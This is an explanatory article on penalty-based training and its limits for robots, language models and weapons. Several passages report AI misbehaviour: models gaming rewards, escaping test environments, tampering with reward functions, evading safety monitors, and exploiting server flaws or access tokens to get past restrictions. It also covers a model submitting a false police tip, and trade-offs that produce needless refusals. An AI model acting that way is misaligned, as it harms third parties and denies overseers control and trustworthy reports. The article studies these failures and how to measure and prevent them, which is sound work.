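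The size of a penalty affects passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, residents, manufacturers and regulators, and Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether a reward serves their interests. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent weights. Governments already publish a figure for deaths, the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million in 2020. If a shortcut saves a company $1 and has a one in 20 million chance of killing somebody, the expected penalty is 58 cents, so a robot maximizing this reward should take the shortcut.

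A published figure is easier to challenge than one that appears only in a training script, and a public body can judge it better than the company that profits from the shortcut. But the figure values small reductions in risk spread over many people. It doesn't imply that anyone may knowingly kill a particular person for a gain of 12 million dollars, and a reward that contains only the figure doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

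Copying penalties from the law also causes problems. Knox and colleagues note that legal penalties come in different units, such as fines, time in court and time in prison, and that they leave out harm to other people. An agent trained on parking fines would also park illegally whenever the space was worth the fine, just as the parents in Haifa arrived late when the extra time was worth the fine.

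There is a good case for making collision penalties vary with the injury, and perhaps for protecting bystanders more than passengers, who agreed to the ride. Varying penalties with the victim's worth is much harder to defend. If designers based each penalty on what the victim would pay to avoid the risk, richer people would get more protection because they can pay more.

Equal penalties don't guarantee equal protection either. A penalty of 100 kept the delivery robot away from a person who was there one time in ten, but not from one who was there one time in a hundred, so the robot hits the second person every time they are there. Similarly, a detector that misses children more often than adults leaves children less protected under the same penalty. Checking for fairness requires comparing the risks that different people face, not just the penalties.

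When such a robot hits somebody, it has followed the best policy for the reward it was given, so the collision is not a malfunction. Knox and colleagues make a related objection to the term "reward hacking", which blames the agent for correctly optimising a flawed reward. The penalty also doesn't compensate the victim. A late parent in Haifa paid the day-care centre, but a collision penalty is a number in a training program, and the injured person receives none of it. The definition of responsibility in Alcaraz's thesis doesn't address this, because it only determines which actions the training should discourage, and Alcaraz writes that other definitions may suit the law better.

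The people who chose the reward and those who approved its use can't fairly call the harm unforeseeable if a short calculation would have given the rate at which the policy would cause it. The engineer who set the penalty may not be the only one responsible. A manager who doubles the reward for each parcel also halves the number of parcels needed to offset the penalty for hitting somebody, so the robot accepts twice the risk for each parcel.

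## Do penalties keep language models within their rules?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat the model as an agent, the state is the text so far, each action adds a token, and an episode is one complete response. Some models can also call tools by writing text that runs a program, sends an email or submits a web form. A forbidden action can be a passage of text, such as instructions for making a poison, or a tool call, such as one that deletes somebody's files.

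A few lines of code can check whether a robot is inside a rectangle, but they can't check whether a language model's advice is dangerous. Another language model usually does that check, and it may apply a written rubric. Like any detector, it can miss violations and raise false alarms.

### A penalty for drifting

Training usually starts from a model that already writes fluently. If that model then maximises a score from another model, it can drift into odd text that scores well, so designers also penalise it for moving away from its starting point. If the starting model would choose a certain token 10% of the time and the new model chooses it 40% of the time, the penalty for writing that token is ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 1.39, multiplied by a weight β. The drift is measured by adding up these logarithms over each response and averaging the totals across the new model's responses, which gives the Kullback–Leibler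 (KL) divergence.

With a harm cost, the whole objective is:

expected task reward − λ × (expected harm cost − d) − β × drift

As before, λ is the multiplier and d is the budget. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the equivalent constrained problem, which is to maximise the reward minus β × drift while keeping the expected harm cost within the budget d.

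For a fixed λ, the best policy gives each response a probability in proportion to

starting probability × e^((reward − λ × cost)/β)

As with the delivery robot that got a bonus for random choices, no finite penalty brings the probability of a harmful answer to zero. For a language model, the penalty needed also depends on the starting probability, so a harmful answer that the starting model often gives needs a larger penalty than one it hardly ever gives.

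In this example, β is 1 and the model receives two requests. The first is dangerous. The starting model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1. Otherwise it gives a harmless answer, with a reward of 1. The second request only sounds dangerous, like asking how to kill a frozen computer process. The starting model answers it 90% of the time, with a reward of 2, and otherwise refuses, with a reward of 0. The detector wrongly gives the answer a cost of 0.5.

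| Multiplier | Harmful answers to the first request | Refusals of the second request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.46% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.003% | 69% |

A language model can avoid the harm penalty by refusing needlessly, just as the robot can avoid its penalty by never leaving the start. Only the task reward and the drift term discourage refusals. Raising the multiplier from 5 to 10 lowers the rate of harmful answers by less than half a percentage point and raises the rate of needless refusals by 54 points. At a multiplier of 10, the model would still give about 31 harmful answers to a million copies of the dangerous request.

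### Safe RLHF and its successors

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Ordinarily, one score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (2023) instead trains a reward model on choices about helpfulness and a cost model on choices about harm, and a multiplier adjusts the weight of the cost during training. Both models score only the finished response, so every token before the last gets a reward and a cost of 0, apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

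The method puts half of the drift charge into the reward and the other half, with its sign reversed, into the cost. It then divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which gives:

(reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) × drift

At a multiplier λ of 9, helpfulness has a weight of 10% and harm a weight of 90%, while the weight of the drift term stays the same. This scaling keeps the updates at a similar size as λ changes. But the weight on harm can never exceed 100%, so a huge multiplier does not have the effect of a huge penalty.

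If β is 2 in the example, harmful answers to the first request fall to 9.9% at a multiplier of 10 and can't fall below 8.4% at any multiplier. Needless refusals of the second request also have a limit, of about 15%. If β is 0.1, the lower limit on harmful answers is less than one in a billion, so the problem is serious only if the drift term is heavy compared with the scale of the costs.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also work with images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier:

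new ln λ = old ln λ + α × λ × excess cost

The multiplier therefore stays positive, but it grows faster as it gets larger. If α × excess stays at 0.05, λ takes ten updates to go from 1 to 1.9, ten more to reach 15.6, and only two more to reach 188. By then, helpfulness has a weight of about 0.5%, so training barely rewards the model for being useful. A cap on λ would prevent this.

The budget in *Safe RLHF* limits only the average cost, so a model could stay within it while reliably giving harmful answers to one rare kind of request. Later methods change the constraint or how it is solved. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem with supervised learning. LARA, the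 method proposed in that paper, does not change the model's parameters and instead applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

All of these methods still respond only to the harm that the cost model recognises.

### A penalty for mishandling an emergency

A model that offers emotional support has to respond differently when somebody mentions suicide. Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a penalty to teach this in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions*. They first trained a small separate network to choose among standard counselling strategies in simulated conversations. Its reward combined scores for the simulated person's improvement, how well the strategy matched the problem, and safety. In high-risk conversations, choosing a safety strategy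 earned a positive reward, and choosing any other strategy earned a penalty.

GPT-4o then wrote responses that followed the network's choices, people reviewed them, and a language model learned to imitate the reviewed responses. The language model therefore learned from examples that a penalised policy had helped to produce, but never received the penalty itself.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often each model failed to recognise a high-risk case:

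| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 44.1% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.7% | 40.7% |

Of two models trained with the same penalty, one missed twice as many cases as the other. Qwen2.5 missed 40.7% of cases after this training, the same share as GPT-4o-mini without it.

To see what the safety reward contributed, the researchers trained Qwen3 again without it. The share of high-risk cases in which the model failed to recognise the emergency rose from 31% to 64%, while its rating for effective strategies rose slightly, from 3.55 to 3.71 out of 5. Nearly all the published rates are close to multiples of 1/59, which suggests that the test had about 59 high-risk cases. If so, the model missed about 18 cases with the safety reward and 38 without it. That difference is unlikely to be an accident of the test sample, but the gap between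 Llama and Qwen3 is only about six cases.

Zhong and colleagues show that the probability of a safety strategy approaches 1 as the penalty goes to infinity, but they say this does not guarantee a safety strategy when the penalty is finite. The trained network gave safety strategies an advantage over the others in 90.8% of high-risk samples, but the penalty did not produce this intended preference in the other 9.2%.

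Their main results count missed emergencies but not false alarms. A model that treated every sad remark as a suicide risk would score perfectly on this measure, although its other ratings would probably suffer. Detecting needless caution would also require testing how often the model refers people to a crisis line when they only want to talk about a bad day.

### What cheating in training does to other behaviour

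Designers can also penalise reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the task, for example by making a test pass without fixing the program. Such a penalty covers only the cheats the designer recognises, so whether the model keeps to its rules also depends a lot on how training affects the rest of its behaviour.

Models can also exploit rewards meant to correct their behavior. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the company gave one model a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model earned it by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. It also wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version of the model that predated these habits, and changed the training tasks. Returning to the earlier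 version removed whatever the model had learned from cheating, which a new penalty would have had to train away.

Anthropic then ran an experiment in the opposite direction, training a large model on 80 real training environments where it knew or suspected a model could cheat. In tests where another language model simulated every tool, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward function, gave bioweapon-making advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models.

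This is good evidence that the effects of rewarding cheating can spread to behaviour that nobody rewarded. It doesn't show that penalising cheating prevents the spread, because the experiment included no models trained in the same environments with such a penalty. Anthropic does report that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking.

IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a similar result in an earlier Anthropic study, from November 2025. An experimental model trained on real coding environments began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to.

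Improvement can also be narrow, so a good result on one forbidden act is little evidence about the others. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic says it has made substantial progress on tests in which earlier models resorted to blackmail, but its newer case studies describe agents that altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human to act for them. The blog doesn't attribute the progress to penalties or the new failures to a lack of them.

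A penalty based on what a monitor detects can also teach a model to conceal its behaviour instead of changing it. Anthropic tries to keep models' written reasoning out of training for this reason, but found in 2026 that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally included it.

### Claude on real websites

Companies train models to respect restrictions, and their incident reports show some of the conditions in which that training fails. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data protected by a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers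 the real-world impact minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news report, explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. On a police web page about an unsolved murder, the model used a form to submit a tip claiming that it had seen somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The list of forbidden actions had a gap, much like the penalties that covered one harmful act and left out an equally bad one.

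In other cases the model got past a clear obstacle. When Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's tool for a scientific analysis, it found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there. Claude Mythos 5 used an access token from a state agency's public dashboard to query the database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The term means working around a restriction instead of stopping when the model can't complete the task as given.

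These cases are evidence that a model trained to follow restrictions can still break one that blocks its task. They don't show how often this happens, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they happened. The cases also don't show that a penalty was too small or targeted the wrong actions, because Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention penalties.

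Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives a count for a more extreme test, in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. The figure is therefore better evidence of what the training achieves without outside controls than of the risk to an ordinary user.

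Earlier in the year, Claude models had broken into real systems in four other exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 481 million transcripts found those four incidents again and nothing else as serious. This doesn't establish a failure rate of four in 481 million, because the scan's first stage, which looked for signs of internet access, sent only 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and a previous search had missed one of the four incidents.

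In those exercises, the evaluators had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic suspects that the models interpreted contrary evidence in a way that let them keep believing this. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording only describes the environment, so a model that finds a working connection breaks no rule by using it.

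Anthropic is changing its training in response. It has also cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations and built a tool, in effect a shield, that blocked all the October cases when Anthropic tested it on them. According to Bot Mutiny, the company acknowledged that alignment training alone isn't sufficient, at least in the short term.

### Explaining the rule

A penalty gives a model an incentive to avoid an act but doesn't explain why the act is wrong. Anthropic's constitution for its general-access Claude models, published in January 2026, explains why Claude should behave in certain ways and keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic hopes that a model that has learned the reason for a rule will also apply that reason in situations no written rule covers. Such a model might recognize that it shouldn't enter invented text in a police tip form, even if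 its instructions don't mention forms.

OpenAI makes a similar argument in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026). The Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. As models take more consequential actions, OpenAI writes, they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It still has hard limits. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) notes that minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries, and that an updated chain of command settles which instructions apply when they conflict.

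*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character. Two of the Spec's new rules address failures that are also hard to prevent with penalties. The first is that models should not get around a prohibition by delegating the act or doing it indirectly. This rule covers substitutes in general instead of one at a time. The second is that models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless somebody explicitly instructs them otherwise. The second rule would have applied directly to the cybersecurity exercises, but so might its exception, since the evaluators had told Claude that everything was simulated.

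A designer can combine penalties with explained principles, using penalties for a few clear prohibitions and explanations for everything else. A document explaining the principles doesn't change a model until someone trains the model on it. One way is to have a grader score responses against the document and use the scores as rewards, which again relies on a detector that makes errors. Another is to train the model to imitate examples or to predict text that explains the principles.

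The evidence so far doesn't settle whether penalties or explained principles are better at keeping models within their rules. Zhong and colleagues compared training with and without a safety reward, but didn't test explaining the reasons for the rules. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments shows what rewarding cheating can do, but it didn't compare penalties with principles either. A fair test would train copies of the same model with each method, then give them the same incentives to break the rules, including some that neither method had covered.

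The October incidents can't substitute for such a test. Haiku 4.5 came out in 2025, before the constitution, and Mythos 5 is not one of the general-access models that the constitution covers. All of these models also went through many kinds of training at once, so outsiders can't attribute a failure to any one kind. OpenAI's models don't provide a comparison yet. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its current models don't fully reflect the new Spec, and that it is still exploring training methods to help them absorb the Spec's principles.

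## What evidence would justify trusting an agent trained with penalties?

Designers use both penalties and explained principles in training, but neither shows how the finished agent behaves. A hospital needs to know what a delivery robot does before letting it into the corridors, and it can't learn this from the reward function. A penalty of 1,000 for hitting somebody shows that the designer wanted to discourage collisions, but not whether training found a policy that avoids them.

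In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023), Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues trained simulated wheeled robots to reach goals among fixed obstacles. They measured how often the trained networks would choose a dangerous move near an obstacle. Totalled over three kinds of move, the score was 1.21 for robots trained with a collision penalty and 1.24 for robots trained without one, where 0 is perfect. Someone who read only the two reward functions would have expected a much larger difference.

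Reading the reward function still helps testers choose which situations to test. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) describes a blocked car that loses reward for every moment it waits. If the car loses 0.1 per second of waiting and 20 for a crash, which ends the run, then without discounting, crashing gives a higher expected return than waiting when the expected wait is more than 200 seconds. A test in which every blockage clears within a minute would not reveal this.

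### Counting clean runs

The simplest evidence is a test with no violations. Suppose each run has the same chance p of a violation, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A policy with a violation rate above 3/n would pass the test less than 5% of the time, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

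| Clean runs | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|
| 19 | 1 in 7 |
| 128 | 1 in 43 |
| 2,400 | 1 in 800 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The first row is the number of poses from which the six-legged Tachyon 3 stood up without a failure, and the second is the number of test episodes per policy in *CRAX*. Both numbers are reasonable for research, but neither could support a claim that a robot is safe around people. At two minutes per delivery, one robot would need more than 11 years of nonstop work to make three million deliveries.

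A single violation raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 2,400 runs with one violation support a bound of only about 1 in 500. The team can't drop the bad run from the count. If they retrain the robot to fix the problem, they have a new policy and must count again from zero.

This assumes that the test detects every violation. If it detects 60% of them at random, 2,400 runs with no detected violations support an upper bound of only 1 in 480 on the violation rate.

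### When the bound lapses

The bound applies only to the test conditions. Suppose the robot never stops for a crouching child, and it encounters one in 1 of every 10,000 runs at the test site. It has a 79% chance of completing 2,400 runs there without a violation. At a primary school, where it encounters a crouching child in 1 of every 100 runs, it will hit a child in about 1% of runs, eight times the rate the test seemed to rule out.

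Runs that resemble each other also provide less evidence. If a simulator has 24 floor plans and the plan determines whether the robot fails, running each plan 100 times provides only as much evidence as 24 independent runs, and the bound on the failure rate is about 12%. Repeating a deterministic simulation from the same starting point adds no evidence.

Pooling results from several agents causes a related problem. The Craftax study tested each setting for about 2,400 episodes, spread over three separately trained agents. Even if no episode had included a forbidden action, the bound of 1 in 800 would have applied only to the average rate across the three agents. With about 800 episodes per agent, the bound for any one of them would be about 1 in 270.

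It is easy to make the mistake of choosing the policy with the fewest violations in testing and then quoting a bound from that same test. Suppose a team trains 20 policies that each break the rule in 1 run out of 800 on average, and tests each one for 2,400 runs. There is a 64% chance that at least one of them shows no violations, even though it is no safer than the rest. The team should test the chosen policy on fresh runs before quoting a bound on its violation rate.

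A team can learn about rare events in far fewer runs by staging the dangerous situation. If the robot stops for a crouching dummy in 300 runs out of 300, it fails in at most 1% of such encounters. If it meets a crouching child in 1 ordinary run out of 10,000, the risk from this hazard is at most one in a million per run. Showing this with ordinary runs would take three million. However, the staged estimate depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure being accurate, on the dummy looking like a child to the robot's sensors, and on somebody having thought to test for crouching children.

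### Checking the network itself

Formal verification can cover every input in a chosen region, while testing only samples a policy's behaviour. A trained network is a fixed formula that turns sensor readings into a score for each action. Given a region of readings and a forbidden action, a verifier either proves that the network never scores that action highest in the region or finds readings for which it does.

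The network controlling Marchesini and colleagues' robot receives 11 laser readings and two numbers for the position of the robot's goal. One rule is that the robot must not go forward if an obstacle is close in front. "Close" means that the front reading is at most 0.05 of its range, which is about the distance the robot needs to turn away at full speed. The other ten readings and the goal position can take any value, so the rule covers a region of possible inputs. The violation rate is the share of that region in which the network picks the forbidden action. Similar rules cover turning left and right.

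Verifying such a rule is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. On ten half-trained networks, a verifier called ProVe took about 2 minutes 37 seconds and found an average violation rate of 76.5%. Trying 10,000 random points in the region took 0.06 seconds and gave 76.2%. Marchesini and colleagues therefore used random points to compute a penalty during training, and kept the verifier for the finished policies. These are its results for the task with moving obstacles:

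| Training | Forward | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Penalty for collisions | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Penalty from sampled violations | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Multiplier | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

The paper's table doesn't state whether these are fractions or percentages, but none of them is zero, so the verifier proved that unsafe choices remained after every kind of training. The new penalty had the lowest total. The multiplier method had the lowest figure for driving forward into an obstacle, though its robots hadn't learned to navigate well in this task. In a larger area with unfamiliar obstacles, robots trained with the new penalty reached 7.7 goals on average, with a collision cost of 17.9. Robots trained without any penalty reached 10.0 goals, with a collision cost of 52.0.

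A violation rate of this kind does not measure how often the robot will crash. It gives equal weight to every combination of readings, including some that no real room could produce, and a robot may rarely come that close to an obstacle. A robot with a violation rate of zero could still crash, because the laser may not register a glass door.

If 10,000 random points show no violation, then by the rule of three the unsafe share of the region is probably below 0.03%. Only a verifier can show that it is zero, and the difference matters when training or an adversary steers the robot towards any unsafe points that the sample missed.

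How large a network a verifier can handle depends as much on the rule being checked as on the network itself. In 2017 the verifier Reluplex proved rules for aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons and five inputs each. Later tools have handled image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters, but only for tiny changes to a given picture. A rule over a wide region is much harder to check, because the verifier may have to split the region into an enormous number of pieces. Rules for a robot that steers by camera are also hard to specify, because nobody can write down which sets of pixels mean "a person is close in front". Marchesini and colleagues leave images to future research.

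### Watching the agent at work

A runtime monitor checks the robot while it works. It can check the speed, the battery, the brakes, or whether the camera images still resemble those from training, and it can slow the robot down, stop it or call somebody. Unlike a shield, it doesn't have to judge every action. For cars, Abouelazm and colleagues describe Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a mathematical model that sits on top of the planner and calculates the worst-case time to a collision.

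A monitor can detect danger correctly but too late to prevent harm. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in half a second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 1.9 metres to stop, so a monitor that detects people from 2 metres away detects them just in time. If somebody raises the speed to 2 metres per second, the robot needs 3 metres to stop, and the same monitor raises the alarm too late to avoid a collision.

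A monitor can also fail at the same moment as the policy. Suppose the policy makes a dangerous mistake in 1 run out of 1,000 and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of these mistakes. If the two fail independently, a mistake gets through in 1 run out of 100,000. But if they share a camera, and glare on it causes half of the policy's mistakes and blinds the monitor too, a mistake gets through in about 1 run out of 2,000. A simple bumper switch may add more safety than a second neural network because it doesn't rely on the camera.

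People will probably start to dismiss a monitor's alarms if most of them are false. If real danger arises in 1 run out of 1,000 and the monitor also fires on 1% of the harmless runs, the person on call gets about ten false alarms for every true one.

The response to an alarm can also do harm. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, then tried to pull over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

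### A safety case for the delivery robot

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often combine such evidence in a safety case, a document that sets out the evidence for a claim about a particular system in a particular place. For the delivery robot, the claim might be that it hits somebody on this floor in at most 1 run out of 100,000.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
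|---|---|---|
| The policy never chooses to enter the restricted cell | A program looks up its choice in every cell | A wrong map, or a robot that misjudges its position |
| Somebody is in its path in at most 1 run out of 100 | Counts from several weeks on the floor | Visiting hours, a new ward |
| It fails to stop in at most 1 such meeting out of 1,000 | 3,000 clean staged runs with dummies | Dummies unlike people, worn brakes |
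| Conditions stay as they were in the tests | A monitor that parks the robot if its speed, software or map changes | A change that the monitor doesn't measure |

Multiplying the figures in the second and third rows gives 1 in 100,000. If each figure holds with 95% confidence, both hold together with at least 90%. If the staged runs use four kinds of dummy equally often, each kind gets 750 runs, so for crouching children alone the test supports only a claim of at most 1 failure in 250 meetings.

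The document should list the penalty of 5 beside the name of whoever chose it, but not in the evidence column. A reviewer can use the number to work out which shortcuts would still increase the robot's total reward. The table's main benefit is that it shows how each claim could fail. If the hospital opens a children's ward, everybody can see which rows need new evidence.

Safety cases can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that its safety case had missed the most important dangers, partly because the people who wrote it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. One protection is to pay someone outside the team to look for flaws in the argument.

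### What the rules for vehicles and AI systems ask for

Carmakers already compile safety cases under ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018. The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics, and developers must grade each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation comes up and how easily somebody could control it. But a car that hits a pedestrian because its learned policy allows that risk has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers this kind of failure, in which a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Developers following it are expected to search for dangerous scenarios they don't yet know about.

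Abouelazm and colleagues found that neither standard defines safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward, which they consider a serious omission. It matters less for judging a finished car, since evidence about the car's behaviour doesn't depend on how designers wrote the reward, but it leaves them to improvise. One collision penalty in the review penalises a crash at 10 metres per second 67 times as heavily as one at 1 metre per second, while many others ignore speed.

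Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must document what the system is designed to optimise, such as its reward, and separately test it against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance. A penalty cannot replace the human oversight that the Act also requires. People must be able to oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to override or stop it, and they must be aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

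These duties mostly don't apply to cars, because the Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval law. The Act also doesn't cover AI used only for military purposes. Under the original text, most of the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems.

### Weapons and human judgment

The most detailed public policy for weapons is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. After any change to the weapon, the military must test again that critical safety features still work. It must also watch for changes in the surroundings that call for more testing. If a weapon can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop the attack or request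 operator input, which amounts to requiring a runtime monitor.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend a base against incoming missiles are among the exceptions, and the requirement can be waived for urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, much as a count of runs without a forbidden action stops being good evidence once the agent or its environment changes.

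The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" without giving a number, though it assigns one official to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A weapon that never fires would have a perfect record, like the delivery robot that never leaves the start, but the directive states that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets.

The directive mainly requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". No reward term supplies that judgment. A designer could penalise a drone for firing without approval, and the drone might learn to always wait for it. But an operator who approves 200 strikes in an hour spends, on average, at most 18 seconds on each, and the drone avoids the penalty whether or not anyone considered who was standing near the target. The directive tries to secure human judgment by other means,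 including controls that trained operators can readily understand and training that covers the weapon's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot either. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so the judgment may come when someone activates it. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the 2023 revision left the wording unchanged and that it has been central to the American position at the United Nations.

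In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update could shorten testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

A Senate committee has drafted a law that would make the existing review process binding. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has never had a clear definition. The draft specifies some of what the phrase involves, including human supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The law would also create a database of failures and near misses, which would provide evidence that no test before deployment can. The article also reports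 that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office responsible for the testing by two thirds.

There is still no international treaty. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that a week of UN talks in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting them. *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. The talks take place under a convention whose 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.
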